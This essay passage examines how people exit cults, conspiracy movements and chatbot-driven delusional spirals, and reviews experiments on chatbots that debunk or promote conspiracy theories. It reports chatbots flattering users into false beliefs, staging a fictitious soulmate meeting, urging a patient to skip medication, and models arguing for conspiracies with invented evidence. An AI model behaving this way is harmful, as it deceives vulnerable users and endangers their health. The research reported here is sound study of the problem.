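Four interviews can't support such a general claim. All four people had left, and their doubts may be the reason they left while others stayed. They also had a motive to remember doubting, since it is less embarrassing to have half-believed that the Earth is flat than to have fully believed it. Matthias and colleagues allow that the doubts may be partly a product of hindsight. Sue's account also counts against the claim, because she said that before her expulsion she "didn't question anything" and believed all of it. Her memory is no more reliable than theirs, but she did not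 choose to leave, so her inclusion in a study of former members didn't depend on doubt in the way theirs may have.

People also took part for months or years while still having some doubts. Allan Brooks doubted chronoarithmics throughout and kept going. If doubts are common, it is more useful to know what makes them grow than whether someone has them.

Matthias and colleagues found that doubt often grew when the doctrine clashed with knowledge or skills central to a person's life. In their clearest case, the flat-earth community asked a participant to help in a professional capacity. The participant had been able to tolerate being a flat-earther in private, but felt it would be unethical to use professional knowledge to support the claim. The participant explained what was wrong with the argument instead, and the community became hostile.

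This kind of clash may be powerful because believers can judge the claim themselves, without trusting an outsider. A surveyor, for example, can recognize a false claim about surveying without relying on NASA. But the participant's own explanation was at least as much about professional ethics as about evidence, and the pattern is based mainly on this one person.

Another participant left after a long conversation with an activist. On YouTube, the activist had invited people who believed that the attacks were an inside job to name the one thing that most convinced them, and had promised to debunk it. After the conversation, the participant dropped one argument after another until too few remained to support the belief. RNZ's *'I was quite embarrassed'* describes a much faster exit. After two years in QAnon, a Sydney man named Jadeja decided that his belief would depend on one supposed proof,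 which involved a phrase Donald Trump had used. A quick search turned up clips of Trump saying it on several other occasions.

In both cases the believer chose which claim to test. Debunking was less effective when someone else chose. The participant who later talked to the activist had watched a debate about September 11, but it didn't address the points that seemed most convincing. Another participant was put off because people debunking flat-earth claims laughed at believers. These accounts rely on memories of what worked, so controlled trials, including recent ones with AI chatbots, are a better test of whether such conversations change beliefs.

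### What failed predictions do

The most famous study of a failed prediction seemed to show that such failures make believers more fervent, even though a failed prediction looks like the ideal outside check, since believers can see the result without having to trust a critic. In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, announced that a flood would devastate North America on December 21 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers beforehand. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined the group with several paid observers, all posing as believers.

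Their book *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) tells how the group waited through the night. When no saucer came, Martin received a message that her followers had spread so much light that the flood had been called off. Members who had turned reporters away now called the newspapers. Festinger explained this with his theory of cognitive dissonance. Someone who has given up a great deal for a belief suffers when the facts contradict it. If fellow believers offer support, the person may ease the conflict by keeping the belief and trying to win converts.

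In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, Kelly (2025) used the researchers' own notes, some newly unsealed, to challenge nearly every part of this story. Martin's followers had been recruiting for months before December. Charles Laughead, a physician and one of her two most important followers, had sent out announcements, and the researchers watched him work hard to convert some visiting teenagers. After the prophecy failed, the group broke up. Within months Martin told a UFO magazine she had not really expected a saucer to pick her up physically.

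The notes also show how much the researchers shaped events. Martin's followers revered Riecken as "Brother Henry". On the decisive night, he mocked her first attempt to explain the failure and walked out. Laughead followed him out and urged him to keep faith. Riecken then went back in and declared that his doubts had gone. Martin brightened and wrote the message that became the book's climax. Another observer invented psychic messages. Nobody can know what the group would have done without the researchers.

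Kelly's evidence that belief simply died is less secure. Martin's remark and Laughead's suggestion that perhaps "our spirits" had been lifted could be retractions, but they could also be the kind of reinterpretation that Festinger predicted. Both dropped the prediction but kept the worldview that had produced it. They went on believing in messages from space and later pursued them in Latin America.

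Riecken's notes are better evidence of residual doubt than any later interview could be, because he wrote them at the time. Laughead admitted that he had struggled with his faith in recent months. He had lost his job over it and said he had burned every bridge. "I can't afford to doubt," he told Riecken. In Rusbult's terms, his investments were sustaining a belief that the evidence no longer supported. However, Riecken had just begged him for reassurance, which may have influenced his answer.

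Other failed predictions mostly harmed the groups that made them. Kelly cites a study of a Baha'i group that lost members, conviction and enthusiasm after a predicted apocalypse did not happen, and two studies in which failed dates hurt recruitment by Jehovah's Witnesses. In a wider review, *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (2025), Kelly finds that groups most often end after a prophecy fails. Earlier scholars thought groups normally survived, partly because surviving groups are much easier to find and study. Groups that drew their predictions from an accepted authority, such as the Bible, did better than those that relied on a leader's private revelations.

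The end of a group doesn't show what each member came to believe, and individuals react to failed predictions at very different speeds. Ashley Vanderbilt, a QAnon follower, expected mass arrests at Joe Biden's inauguration in January 2021. She told BuzzFeed News that when the day passed without incident, she finally saw that it was all untrue. Jo, one of the former Witnesses in Ransom and colleagues' study, had expected Armageddon in 1975. She became suspicious when it didn't come, but did not leave until 18 years later.

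### Deprogramming, exit counseling and keeping in touch

In the 1970s, some parents who were unwilling to wait for doubts to grow paid deprogrammers to seize their adult children, hold them in a house or motel, and argue with them for days until they renounced the group. Some of those seized later said they were grateful. Steven Hassan, who devised the BITE model, left the Unification Church after a deprogramming in 1976, though he later favored voluntary methods.

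Such successes are hard to interpret, because many members would have left within a year or two anyway and a captive has an obvious reason to fake a change of mind. In 1991, Jason Scott, an 18-year-old member of a Pentecostal church in Washington state, pretended to be persuaded after several days of confinement, then escaped when his captors took him out to dinner. A jury later awarded him nearly $5 million. Abduction is a crime in many circumstances, and it can destroy a person's trust in their family. It also confirms the group's warnings about hostile outsiders.

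Exit counseling developed as the voluntary alternative to abducting members. The member agrees to talk and may stop at any time. The counselor, often a former member, explains how the group recruits and supplies facts its leaders have withheld. The evidence comes mostly from counselors' and families' accounts of their own cases, and members who agree to meet may already be inclined to leave. Exit counseling is less risky than abduction, but a family that surprises a member with a counselor may not get another chance to talk.

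In a third approach, the family does less. Former QAnon followers and experts interviewed for the Associated Press' *Moving on from QAnon?* recommend listening instead of lecturing and turning the conversation to shared interests. They warn that mockery may isolate the believer further. The aim is to preserve a pull factor, so that a member who begins to doubt has someone to go to.

Research on other kinds of exit gives this approach some indirect support. Altier, Thoroughgood and Horgan cite a report that al-Qaeda members who stayed in touch with family and friends outside were more likely to withdraw. They also cite studies in which a committed mentor helped people give up crime. This doesn't prove that contact causes exit, since less committed members probably find it easier to keep in touch. The studies also concern relationships in general, not the advice to avoid arguing. People can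 stay close to someone while openly disagreeing with them, as the student's wife did in Lofland and Stark's study.

Keeping in touch can be hard on relatives, who may spend years listening to accusations against people they care about. It can also be unsafe if the believer is violent or is refusing medical treatment for a child. But if the believer is an adult in no immediate danger, keeping in touch is the easiest of the three approaches to reverse if it goes badly.

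### What leaving costs

Leaving an online community can take more than closing a browser tab. One of Matthias and colleagues' participants, who described flat-earthers phoning people's employers, decided to disappear quietly. Another switched on a tablet six or seven months after leaving and found 128 missed calls from members, along with a good deal of hatred.

Under the formal rules of Jehovah's Witnesses, a committee of three elders can expel a baptized member, and other members must then shun that person. They must also shun anyone who resigns. Some people try to "fade" by quietly no longer attending, but this offers little protection. Jo left in 1993, and her son kept seeing her until 2011, when he and his family didn't arrive for a dinner she had cooked. Sue compared her loss to a plane crash that had killed everyone she knew, except that they were all still living their lives.

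Shunning can bring people back without changing what they think. Claire was 15 when the elders first expelled her. All her friends were Jehovah's Witnesses, and to regain them she had to sit at the back of the hall, ignored by everybody, until the elders readmitted her. A participant in Matthias and colleagues' study had seen flat-earthers leave and then return because they were lonely or had been making money from their channels. Such returns reflect a lack of alternatives more than the strength of the doctrine.

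Fear and shame can last for years after someone leaves a group. Björkmark, Nynäs and Koskinen (2021), in *Living Between Two Different Worlds*, interviewed 18 people in Finland who had left Jehovah's Witnesses, Pentecostal churches and other demanding groups. Some still feared hell, one kept thinking about the wasted years, and others described emptiness. Interviewees also felt relief, joy and a new sense of freedom, often alongside the pain. The researchers deliberately recruited people who had found leaving difficult, mainly through a support organization for victims of religion, so the study can't show how often leaving goes badly.

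People who leave a conspiracy community lose, among other things, a sense of importance. One former flat-earther recalled feeling like they had become "somebody", superior to all those people with PhDs. Giving up the belief meant being an ordinary person again, and one who had been wrong. Engel and colleagues reported depression, anxiety, distrust and isolation among their interviewees, and found that communities of former believers helped some of them by offering empathy. Leaving with others may help too. John, the youngest of the former Witnesses, left with his mother and brother and said it had brought them closer.

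### When Reddit closed the forums

Russo, Styzcen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Content Moderation Lead Users Away from Fringe Movements?*, examined whether a website can push people toward such a community by shutting the one they are in. They studied r/exredpill, a Reddit forum for people trying to leave the "manosphere", a cluster of anti-feminist movements that includes the Red Pill. Between 2018 and 2021 Reddit quarantined three large manosphere forums, hiding them from search and showing visitors a warning before they entered. It later banned two of them.

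The researchers compared activity on r/exredpill in the 120 days before and after each event, using 48 other forums with a similar mix of users to estimate what would have happened without the event. Quarantines had no clear effect on activity. Activity rose by 88 percent after one ban and 65 percent after the other. Both increases were larger than the one that followed a deadly van attack by a self-described member of one of the movements. In a sample of 200 comments by new arrivals, 94 percent contained neither manosphere views nor attacks on the forum.

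These percentages represent small numbers of people. One ban brought an estimated 46 extra people to r/exredpill from a forum that had had some 50,000 regular contributors over its lifetime. The other brought an estimated 21 from a forum that had had more than 120,000. Many of those contributors must have stopped taking part before the bans, but even so, only a tiny fraction of members responded by seeking help to leave.

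Russo and colleagues regard their figures as a minimum because they could not see people who only read the forum or who came back under a new name. Posting in a recovery forum also doesn't prove that someone has changed their mind. Some of the 67 may have been looking for the most similar forum still open to discuss the same grievances, although the friendly tone of most comments makes this less likely as a general explanation.

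Only the bans had an effect, which may be because a ban removes the group's company and attention all at once and a warning page does not. But a ban gives nobody a reason to think the doctrine is false, and people can still find the same company elsewhere. Earlier research found that some users of banned forums moved to less regulated sites, where their views may have hardened. Russo and colleagues did not count how many users moved to such sites after these two bans, so that number can't be compared with the 67 who turned up at r/exredpill.

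## How people leave chatbot spirals

Most of the evidence on how people leave chatbot spirals comes from news interviews. The rest comes from a few case reports by clinicians and one small set of research interviews. Eight of the 185 reports that Morrin and colleagues analyzed mention recovery, but this is not a recovery rate because the reports came from a form people filled in to report harm. These accounts can show some of the ways people leave, but not how common each one is.

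### Failed tests and outside checks

Micky Small, the Los Angeles writer, stopped believing ChatGPT after waiting twice for the woman it had said was her soulmate. *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (Bond, 2026) draws on Small's transcripts. ChatGPT set the first meeting for April 27, 2025, just before sunset, at a bench overlooking the sea. Small checked the place beforehand and found no bench, so ChatGPT moved the meeting to a beach a mile away. She waited there until half an hour after sunset. When she asked what had happened, ChatGPT dropped Solara, the persona it had been using with her, and apologized in its ordinary voice for leading her to expect a real meeting. Then it became Solara again and told her that her soulmate had not been ready.

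Small got an explanation almost at once, and it had to satisfy only her. Dorothy Martin's followers also got an explanation on the night the flying saucers failed to come, but it had to satisfy a roomful of people, one of whom had walked out.

ChatGPT set the second meeting for 3:14 p.m. on May 24 at a Los Angeles bookstore. Nobody came, and Small told CBS News that this was the moment her spiral ended. She told ChatGPT that it had now done this twice, and it agreed. Its admission can't be the whole reason she stopped believing, because it had also apologized after the first meeting. Perhaps a second failure was harder to excuse.

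Chad Nicholls, a software engineer in Ohio, believed he had discovered a way to teach AI empathy, and he spent six months trying to build a therapeutic chatbot with it. The chatbot failed every time he tested it. Whenever he asked ChatGPT whether the project was real, it assured him that the project was.

Failure was easier to explain away in the software test than in the bookstore test, because software that fails may just need more work, while a soulmate is either there at 3:14 or not. Jadeja, the former QAnon follower, had decided in advance what result would change his mind. Nicholls apparently had not, and he asked ChatGPT to interpret each failure.

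Allan Brooks got out of his chatbot spiral by checking his theory with Gemini. His is still the clearest case of an outside check ending a spiral. The patient Shah and Morrin describe also entered one of his prompts into a different model and got a reply suggesting he speak to a doctor. He doesn't say when he did this, so the reply may have played no part in his recovery.

### Recognizing one's own story

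Nicholls began to get out when he saw Brooks on television. ChatGPT had told Nicholls that he was the only person qualified to make his discoveries, but it had made very similar claims to Brooks. Nicholls told Dupré in an interview that he remembered thinking, "What are the odds?" James, the technology worker who thought ChatGPT was a trapped god, was still trying to free it when he came across the New York Times article about Brooks. He told NPR that he recognized himself within a few paragraphs. He sent the article to friends, who had known he was excited about an AI project but not how deeply he had been drawn in.

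A story like Brooks's can work where an argument fails because the reader doesn't have to decide whether the discovery is real. The reader only has to notice that ChatGPT has also told someone else that he is unique. The story also gives the reader an ordinary explanation for the messages, which is that ChatGPT tends to produce them.

But finding other people with the same experience can strengthen a belief. Users who met through spiralism took their shared symbols as a sign that something real was behind them. Brooks's story differed because it ended with him checking the claim and finding it false. His story doesn't persuade everyone. Brooks told Dupré that for every email from someone like Nicholls, he gets another from a person still in a spiral who insists that he was never deluded and had been onto something.

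There is less evidence that a stranger's story prompts people to start leaving a group. Former conspiracy believers and former Jehovah's Witnesses have described getting help from others like them, but mainly after they had left. Such stories may also prompt people to leave, particularly if a leader has told each follower that they are special.

### The Human Line support group

The Human Line Project tries to prompt this kind of recognition. Etienne Brisson, a business coach in Quebec, founded it after a relative who believed ChatGPT was sentient spent three weeks in hospital against their will. Its support group began with four people chatting on Reddit. By 2026, CBS News reported that it had more than 300 members, including friends and relatives. They meet on Discord, an app for text chat and group calls.

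At first almost anyone could join the group. Some people who were still in crisis posted long messages, often written by a chatbot, about their beliefs, or argued that these beliefs were true. Moderators now speak to each applicant by video before letting them in. New members then write an introduction explaining why they came. They can read everyone else's, and moderators find that people who do so quickly see how alike the stories are. Some members only read for the first few days, or listen to a call with their camera and microphone off.

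Relatives have their own channel because they and the people coming out of spirals often have different needs. People who have just come out of a spiral like to talk through the details, sometimes with reverence for their chatbot. That can be painful for someone like Dex, a pseudonymous moderator whose marriage ended after his wife came to believe she was in touch with spirits through ChatGPT. The two sides still meet on a weekly call. James told NPR that hearing from relatives shows him where a spiral leads if a person doesn't stop. He also values the group's disagreement and slow replies, which he didn't get from ChatGPT.

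Some members go back to their chatbot. The moderators then write to tell them they can return to the group, and Brooks says they often do within a week or ten days. Jehovah's Witnesses, by contrast, shun the members they expel. The moderators' practice is closer to the advice former QAnon followers give families, which is to keep in touch.

Brisson and Brooks say they have had most success with people who already doubt their beliefs. Moderators also find that scientific delusions can sometimes be disproved, while spiritual, religious and conspiratorial ones are much harder to disprove. These are practitioners' impressions, and nobody has measured how members fare. The first impression is probably right, but the group's rules partly explain it, since people with no doubts have little reason to apply and may not get through the video call.

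The second impression fits Brooks and his mathematics but not Small or Nicholls. Small's beliefs were spiritual, yet a missed appointment at the bookstore ended her spiral, while Nicholls kept his technical belief through months of failed tests. It may matter more whether a belief leads to a definite prediction that will soon come true or fail. The missed appointment could test only part of what Small believed, and she still believes in past lives, as she did before the spiral.

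### What people told researchers at Stanford

Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) report the most systematic interviews so far in *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions*. Starting in November 2025, they held 60- to 90-minute interviews with people from an online community for those who had been through a spiral. They had 15 participants by April 2026, but the published findings cover the first nine.

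Many of the nine participants had started with practical tasks and drifted into emotional support, role-play or long collaborations on complicated theories. According to the team's summary, *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (2026), some came to treat the chatbot as an "intellectual authority", and some publicized their work or tried to patent it. Participants rejected the concerns of relatives and others.

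Looking back, they partly attributed the experience to what they had wanted. One described the chatbot as playing on what a person strives for most, "discovery and visibility and validation", and another saw a shortcut to being remembered. One said, "I was just wrong". Another had tried to get the chatbot to help analyze the spiral, much as Brooks had asked ChatGPT for reality checks.

Relatives' concern may have worked for people who were never interviewed. Anyone who listened to a worried spouse in the first week would probably not have had a spiral serious enough to bring them to this community. The interviewees had also spent time with others who called the experience a spiral. Like some former Jehovah's Witnesses, they may have picked up part of their explanation afterwards, so their nine similar accounts may be less independent than they look.

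### Families and clinicians

Relatives who can't argue someone out of a belief may still be able to get them to a doctor. Shah and Morrin's patient, a man in his thirties, arrived at an emergency department with his partner and a friend after a week of strange behavior, which began after he took a large dose of magic mushrooms along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. He at first refused an antipsychotic, citing ChatGPT's advice, but agreed to take it after doctors detained him. Staff wrote "no ChatGPT" into his care plan. Within two weeks he was sleeping normally and his grandiose ideas were fading. He later called the episode a "drug, music, AI, spiritual psychosis".

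*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl with mania. Her parents took her phone away and found thousands of messages with a chatbot, which had assured her that someone she liked returned her feelings and suggested that she had supernatural powers. Her mania cleared after three weeks of intensive treatment at home, which included an antipsychotic. About two months after she first came to hospital, she became depressed, and doctors diagnosed bipolar disorder.

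Neither case can show how much losing the chatbot helped. The man was also staying off recreational drugs, catching up on sleep and taking medication. The girl was on medication too, and was probably getting over a virus.

Palaniyappan and Krishnadas give the most detail on how clinicians talked to a patient about his chatbot. The 19-year-old called it Noah and described it as the only person who understood him. When he worried about his antipsychotic tablets, Noah agreed that all chemicals were poisons and encouraged him to skip doses. A peer-support worker won his trust and learned about these conversations. The team then told him they were concerned that Noah's advice had put his health at risk, but avoided debating whether it was right. In four weekly sessions, they explained why chatbots tend to agree with people. They worked with him on a plan to delete the chat history, turn off memory,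 use the chatbot only for short supervised tasks and get his main support from a group that met in person.

Over about three months his conviction weakened, and he began to complain that Noah had misled him about his medication. Many former group members report similar disillusionment with their leaders. However, the team had also replaced his tablets with long-acting injections, and his condition closely followed how regularly he had them, so the injections may well explain most of the change.

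### What people tried in order to stop

Many heavy users who want to stop hold no false belief. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 334 Reddit posts and comments by people who described their own chatbot use as addictive, and identified three types. In escapist roleplay (125 cases), people became absorbed in stories they made up with the chatbot. In pseudosocial companionship (86), they were attached to it as if to a friend or partner. In epistemic rabbit holes (13), they could not stop asking it questions.

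Only 79 entries included a rating of something the writer had tried. The most common method was to cut down or quit, often by deleting the app, and writers called this helpful in 13 entries but not in 15 others. People hooked on roleplay rated substitutes much more favorably, calling activities such as writing stories, drawing or taking up a hobby helpful in 18 of 19 entries. Spending more time with other people helped all four companionship users who rated it and none of the three roleplayers.

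The pattern makes sense because people need a replacement for what they miss, whether that is a story or company. It also fits the formula for commitment, in which a better alternative makes it easier to leave. But seven people is a very small sample. If four of the seven were going to find company helpful anyway, chance alone would put all four in the companionship group once in 35 times, and comparing several methods, as the researchers did, makes a chance match more likely. Deleting the app may also be more effective than it looks, because people tend to try it first and some who fail with it succeed later by another method.

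These results are only suggestive for belief spirals. The 13 people in epistemic rabbit holes come closest to Brooks in how they used the chatbot, but compulsive questioning defines the type, and their beliefs may have been accurate. The posts also stop at the end of April 2025, before Brooks asked about pi. *Rise of the 12-step program for AI addiction* (Coleman, 2026) reports that online groups have since begun adapting the methods of Alcoholics Anonymous for people hooked on chatbots.

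### When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o

Millions of people lost access to GPT-4o, the model behind most of the spirals in Moore and colleagues' logs, without choosing to. Wu (2026) traces the changes in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users, then brought it back within days after protests. In September, the company confirmed that ChatGPT might switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, even if the user had picked a different one. On February 13, 2026, OpenAI permanently retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, with about two weeks' notice. One reason OpenAI (2026) gave was that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day.

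Many of the people who protested were grieving. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #keep4o from nine days in August 2025. About 27 percent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13 percent described relying on it for work or other practical purposes. One user wrote, "I lost Solace today," apparently naming a chatbot persona. Others objected mainly to having no say. In *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which compares Japanese and English reactions, one Japanese user reports crying all morning.

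Some users have stayed attached to GPT-4o. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, found supporters still campaigning to save the model eight months after its retirement. One proposed that OpenAI release the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that others could run it.

Users who lose a chatbot sometimes try to move the relationship elsewhere. Lai cites research finding that when the companion app Soulmate shut down, some users tried to "reincarnate" their companion on another service, while others mourned it as dead. The same split appeared in China in July 2026, when at least two large platforms removed user-created companions on the day new rules against encouraging emotional dependence took effect. 冷杉RECORD's *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* (2026), a magazine feature, describes users who loaded years of chats into programs on their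 own computers. Another user, Cheng Yu, chose to say goodbye instead, but a month later she was still rereading old messages at night.

None of this shows whether losing GPT-4o ended anybody's false belief. Lai and Wu studied why people wanted the model back, and a person can miss a chatbot while knowing exactly what it is. Their samples would also leave out anyone whose delusion faded when GPT-4o disappeared, because that person would have had no reason to post #keep4o. The Human Line's moderators have seen false beliefs outlast the chatbot in some people.

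The withdrawal was also a weak test because ChatGPT remained available. A user could take the same theory to GPT-5, which also produced delusional messages in the logs, though far fewer of them. OpenAI also kept GPT-4o available to software developers, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) gives January 14, 2027, as the end date for that access.

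Like Reddit's bans on manosphere forums, the model's withdrawal also gave people no reason to doubt their beliefs. Someone who believes a model is conscious may even see its retirement as a killing. This is a reason to be cautious about sudden removal, but it doesn't show that gradual removal would have been kinder or more effective.

### Which goes first, the chatbot or the belief?

People often leave groups before they stop believing, but in the best-documented chatbot cases, people stopped believing first. Small stopped believing at the bookstore and still uses chatbots, which she finds helpful. When she feels drawn in, she returns the chatbot to what she calls "assistant mode". One Stanford interviewee said they would not stop using chatbots because chatbots made them too productive.

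There are good reasons to expect this difference. Chatbot users have no elders who can expel them, and Small could also get help outlining a screenplay from the same product that generated claims about her past lives. But most people who tell their stories to journalists and researchers have changed their minds. Someone who quit ChatGPT and still believes it was a god probably wouldn't describe the experience as a spiral, so the opposite order may be more common than it appears.

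Former users and former group members describe some of the same losses. Small missed having a sense of purpose, and Dex has heard others in the support group say how important they felt, much like the flat-earther who had become "somebody". Users can also remain fond of the chatbot. One person in Moore and colleagues' study accepted that the chatbot was only an AI and might have lied, but still told it that "a better and true friend wouldn't just turn their back after one fight".

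Chatbot users don't face the kind of shunning that former Jehovah's Witnesses do, although some products make leaving feel like a betrayal. Character.AI, a companion service, warned people deleting their accounts that they would lose "the love that we shared", in a message quoted by Shen and colleagues. The closest match to the social harm of leaving a group may be the damage that a spiral has already done to family relationships, because a person who has spent months dismissing their family's worries has to return to them knowing that the family was right.

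## When evidence given in conversation changes a belief

Allan Brooks gave up his theory after one chatbot contradicted another, but a single case can't show how often a contrary answer from a chatbot changes a belief. Psychologists have tested this on thousands of people. Their experiments concern conspiracy theories, so applying the results to someone like Brooks requires further argument.

### The first debunking experiments

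In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) suspected that earlier corrections had failed because they were too general. Believers often know more about their theory than the people who argue with them, and two believers in the same theory may rely on different evidence. A chatbot, unlike a leaflet, can respond to the particular evidence each believer relies on.

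American participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, condensed each theory into one sentence, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The analysis excluded anyone who rated theirs below 50. A randomly chosen 60 percent then exchanged three rounds of messages with the model, which was instructed to talk them out of the theory and given their reasons for believing it. The others discussed something unrelated, such as whether cats are better than dogs. The conversations took 8.4 minutes on average.

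In the first study, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the debunking group than in the comparison group, and in the second it fell by 12.3 points more. Both drops were about a fifth of the original belief. In the first study, 27 percent of the debunking group ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2 percent of the comparison group, so most people became less sure of their belief but did not reject it. Belief had not significantly recovered when the researchers contacted participants from that study ten days and two months later.

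The model persuaded people mostly with accurate information. A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 sampled claims as true and the other as misleading. The conversations did not significantly lower belief among participants who had named real conspiracies, such as the CIA's MK Ultra experiments. That is encouraging, but these participants made up only 1.2 percent of cases.

The researchers later had to correct the paper. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, a notice from the journal's publisher, they had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. In September 2026 they posted a corrected archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, with slightly smaller samples. The corrected data still show a reduction of about 20 percent that persists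 at two months, though the exact figures may differ from those in the original article. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan says that he and his students reproduced the result in two independent experiments. These experiments support the result more strongly than a reanalysis of the same data could.

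### Why the conversations work

Chatbots seem to change beliefs mainly by presenting specific facts. *Just the facts* (2025), by the same team, varied the conversation in eight ways with 1,297 people. Debunking still worked when participants knew that the chatbot was meant to change their minds, when its answers were short, and when it supplied information without otherwise trying to persuade. It stopped working only when the chatbot had to persuade people without counterevidence.

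Who people think they are talking to matters less. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert, whom many took to be human. The label made no significant difference. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, a separate team, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), concludes that chatbots succeed despite people knowing they are AI, not because of it.

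Appealing to a person's values did not significantly increase the effect either. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Arguments tailored to participants' values lowered belief about as much as arguments tailored to their claims. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues report that debunking also reduced beliefs tied to prejudice.

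This fits what some former believers recall, including the flat-earther whose professional knowledge conflicted with the doctrine. But the facts in these experiments came from a chatbot instructed to correct people.

### When the chatbot argues for the conspiracy

A chatbot with the opposite instructions can be just as persuasive. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and all rated their belief in it between 25 and 75. A chatbot then argued for or against the theory. In three of the four experiments, its instructions allowed it to invent evidence. Conversations typically lasted five to ten minutes.

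The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o that the safety research group FAR.AI had altered to remove its safeguards. Belief rose by an average of 13.6 points when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The difference in size between these effects could easily be due to chance. In the second experiment, GPT-4o with its safeguards in place argued for conspiracies just as readily. It raised belief by 11.9 points when arguing for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when arguing against it.

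Very large changes in belief were more often toward the truth. In the first experiment, debunking moved 16 percent of people by 40 points or more, while promotion moved 7 percent that far. Costello and colleagues suggest that truth may have an advantage when people change their minds substantially. But part of the gap may come from the scale. Participants started at 55 on average, and someone who started at 65 could fall by 40 points but not rise by 40.

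In the first two experiments, participants also rated the chatbot more highly when it promoted the conspiracy. In the first, they rated the strength of the misleading chatbot's arguments at 4.11 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.84 for the debunking chatbot. They found the misleading chatbot more informative and more collaborative, and their trust in AI rose more after talking to it. One likely reason is that they had chosen theories they half believed, so the misleading chatbot agreed with part of what they already thought. A developer who trained a model on ratings like these would reward it for misleading people.

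After the final ratings, participants who had talked to the misleading chatbot read a warning that it might have used false information. Another copy of GPT-4o then rebutted the first chatbot's false claims one by one. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below its starting level. In the second, it ended about 3 points below its starting level.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to correcting a chatbot spiral, because a chatbot had strengthened the false belief. But the correction came within minutes. Everyone who had been misled also received both the warning and the rebuttal, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The correcting model had the whole misleading conversation in its context and still contradicted it. This is relevant to Brooks's case because it suggests that a misleading history doesn't necessarily prevent a model from correcting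 it when the model has clear instructions to do so.

### An instruction to tell the truth

In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it was on. Promotion then raised belief by an average of 4.6 points, about two-thirds less than in the earlier experiments, while debunking still lowered it by 11 points. The researchers recruited each sample separately, and the third was about a decade younger on average. But age had no reliable connection with how far people moved, so it probably doesn't explain the result.

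The instruction worked partly because the model made no real case for the theory in about 15 percent of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote a conspiracy. In those conversations, it often ended up arguing against the theory as it listed accurate facts, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points. When the model did argue for the theory, its effect was 64 percent as large as the ordinary GPT-4o's. Like the truthful bot in Chandra and colleagues' simulation, it could still mislead people by choosing which true facts to mention.

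The fourth experiment compared four leading models of the time, which kept their usual safeguards but were allowed to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually refused or argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points even among people it had been told to mislead. A capable model can therefore resist an instruction to deceive.

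A model that recognizes an open request to lie could still be drawn into a spiral. Nobody had instructed ChatGPT to convince Brooks that he had discovered a new mathematics. The pressure came from his messages and ChatGPT's own earlier replies.

### Theories about events still in the news

Debunkers of older conspiracy theories can draw on decades of investigation. To see what happens without that advantage, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, ran experiments within days of the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of Charlie Kirk, a conservative political activist, in September 2025. By then, investigators had found no manifesto and no clear motive in the Trump case, while somewhat more had come out about Kirk's killer.

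The researchers gave Google's Gemini a set of confirmed facts, debunked rumors and open questions. They analyzed results from people who held a conspiratorial view of the event, 472 in the Trump experiment and 1,042 in the Kirk experiment. Some discussed their view with Gemini, some read a list of 15 facts, and the rest debated cats and dogs. In both experiments, the debunking conversation lowered belief by about 7 points more than the pet debate did. It also lowered belief by about 6 points more than the list did, so using the facts to address each person's own theory seems to have helped.

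An effect of 7 points is about half what the 2024 experiments found, although the models and participants also differed. When facts about Trump's attacker were scarce, Gemini relied less on evidence and more on other approaches, such as asking questions and urging caution about what nobody yet knew. This is consistent with the finding that counterevidence is essential, because Gemini had a fact sheet, and pointing out that nobody has produced evidence of a plot is also a factual reply.

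The method also had practical problems. Kirk was killed after Gemini was trained, and in 34 conversations the model wrongly denied the murder, even though its instructions described it. In the Trump experiment, 32 people quit during or after the debunking conversation, compared with three in the pet debate and none of those who read the list. The researchers counted them as unchanged, so the average effect is a conservative estimate. More people would probably quit outside a paid survey.

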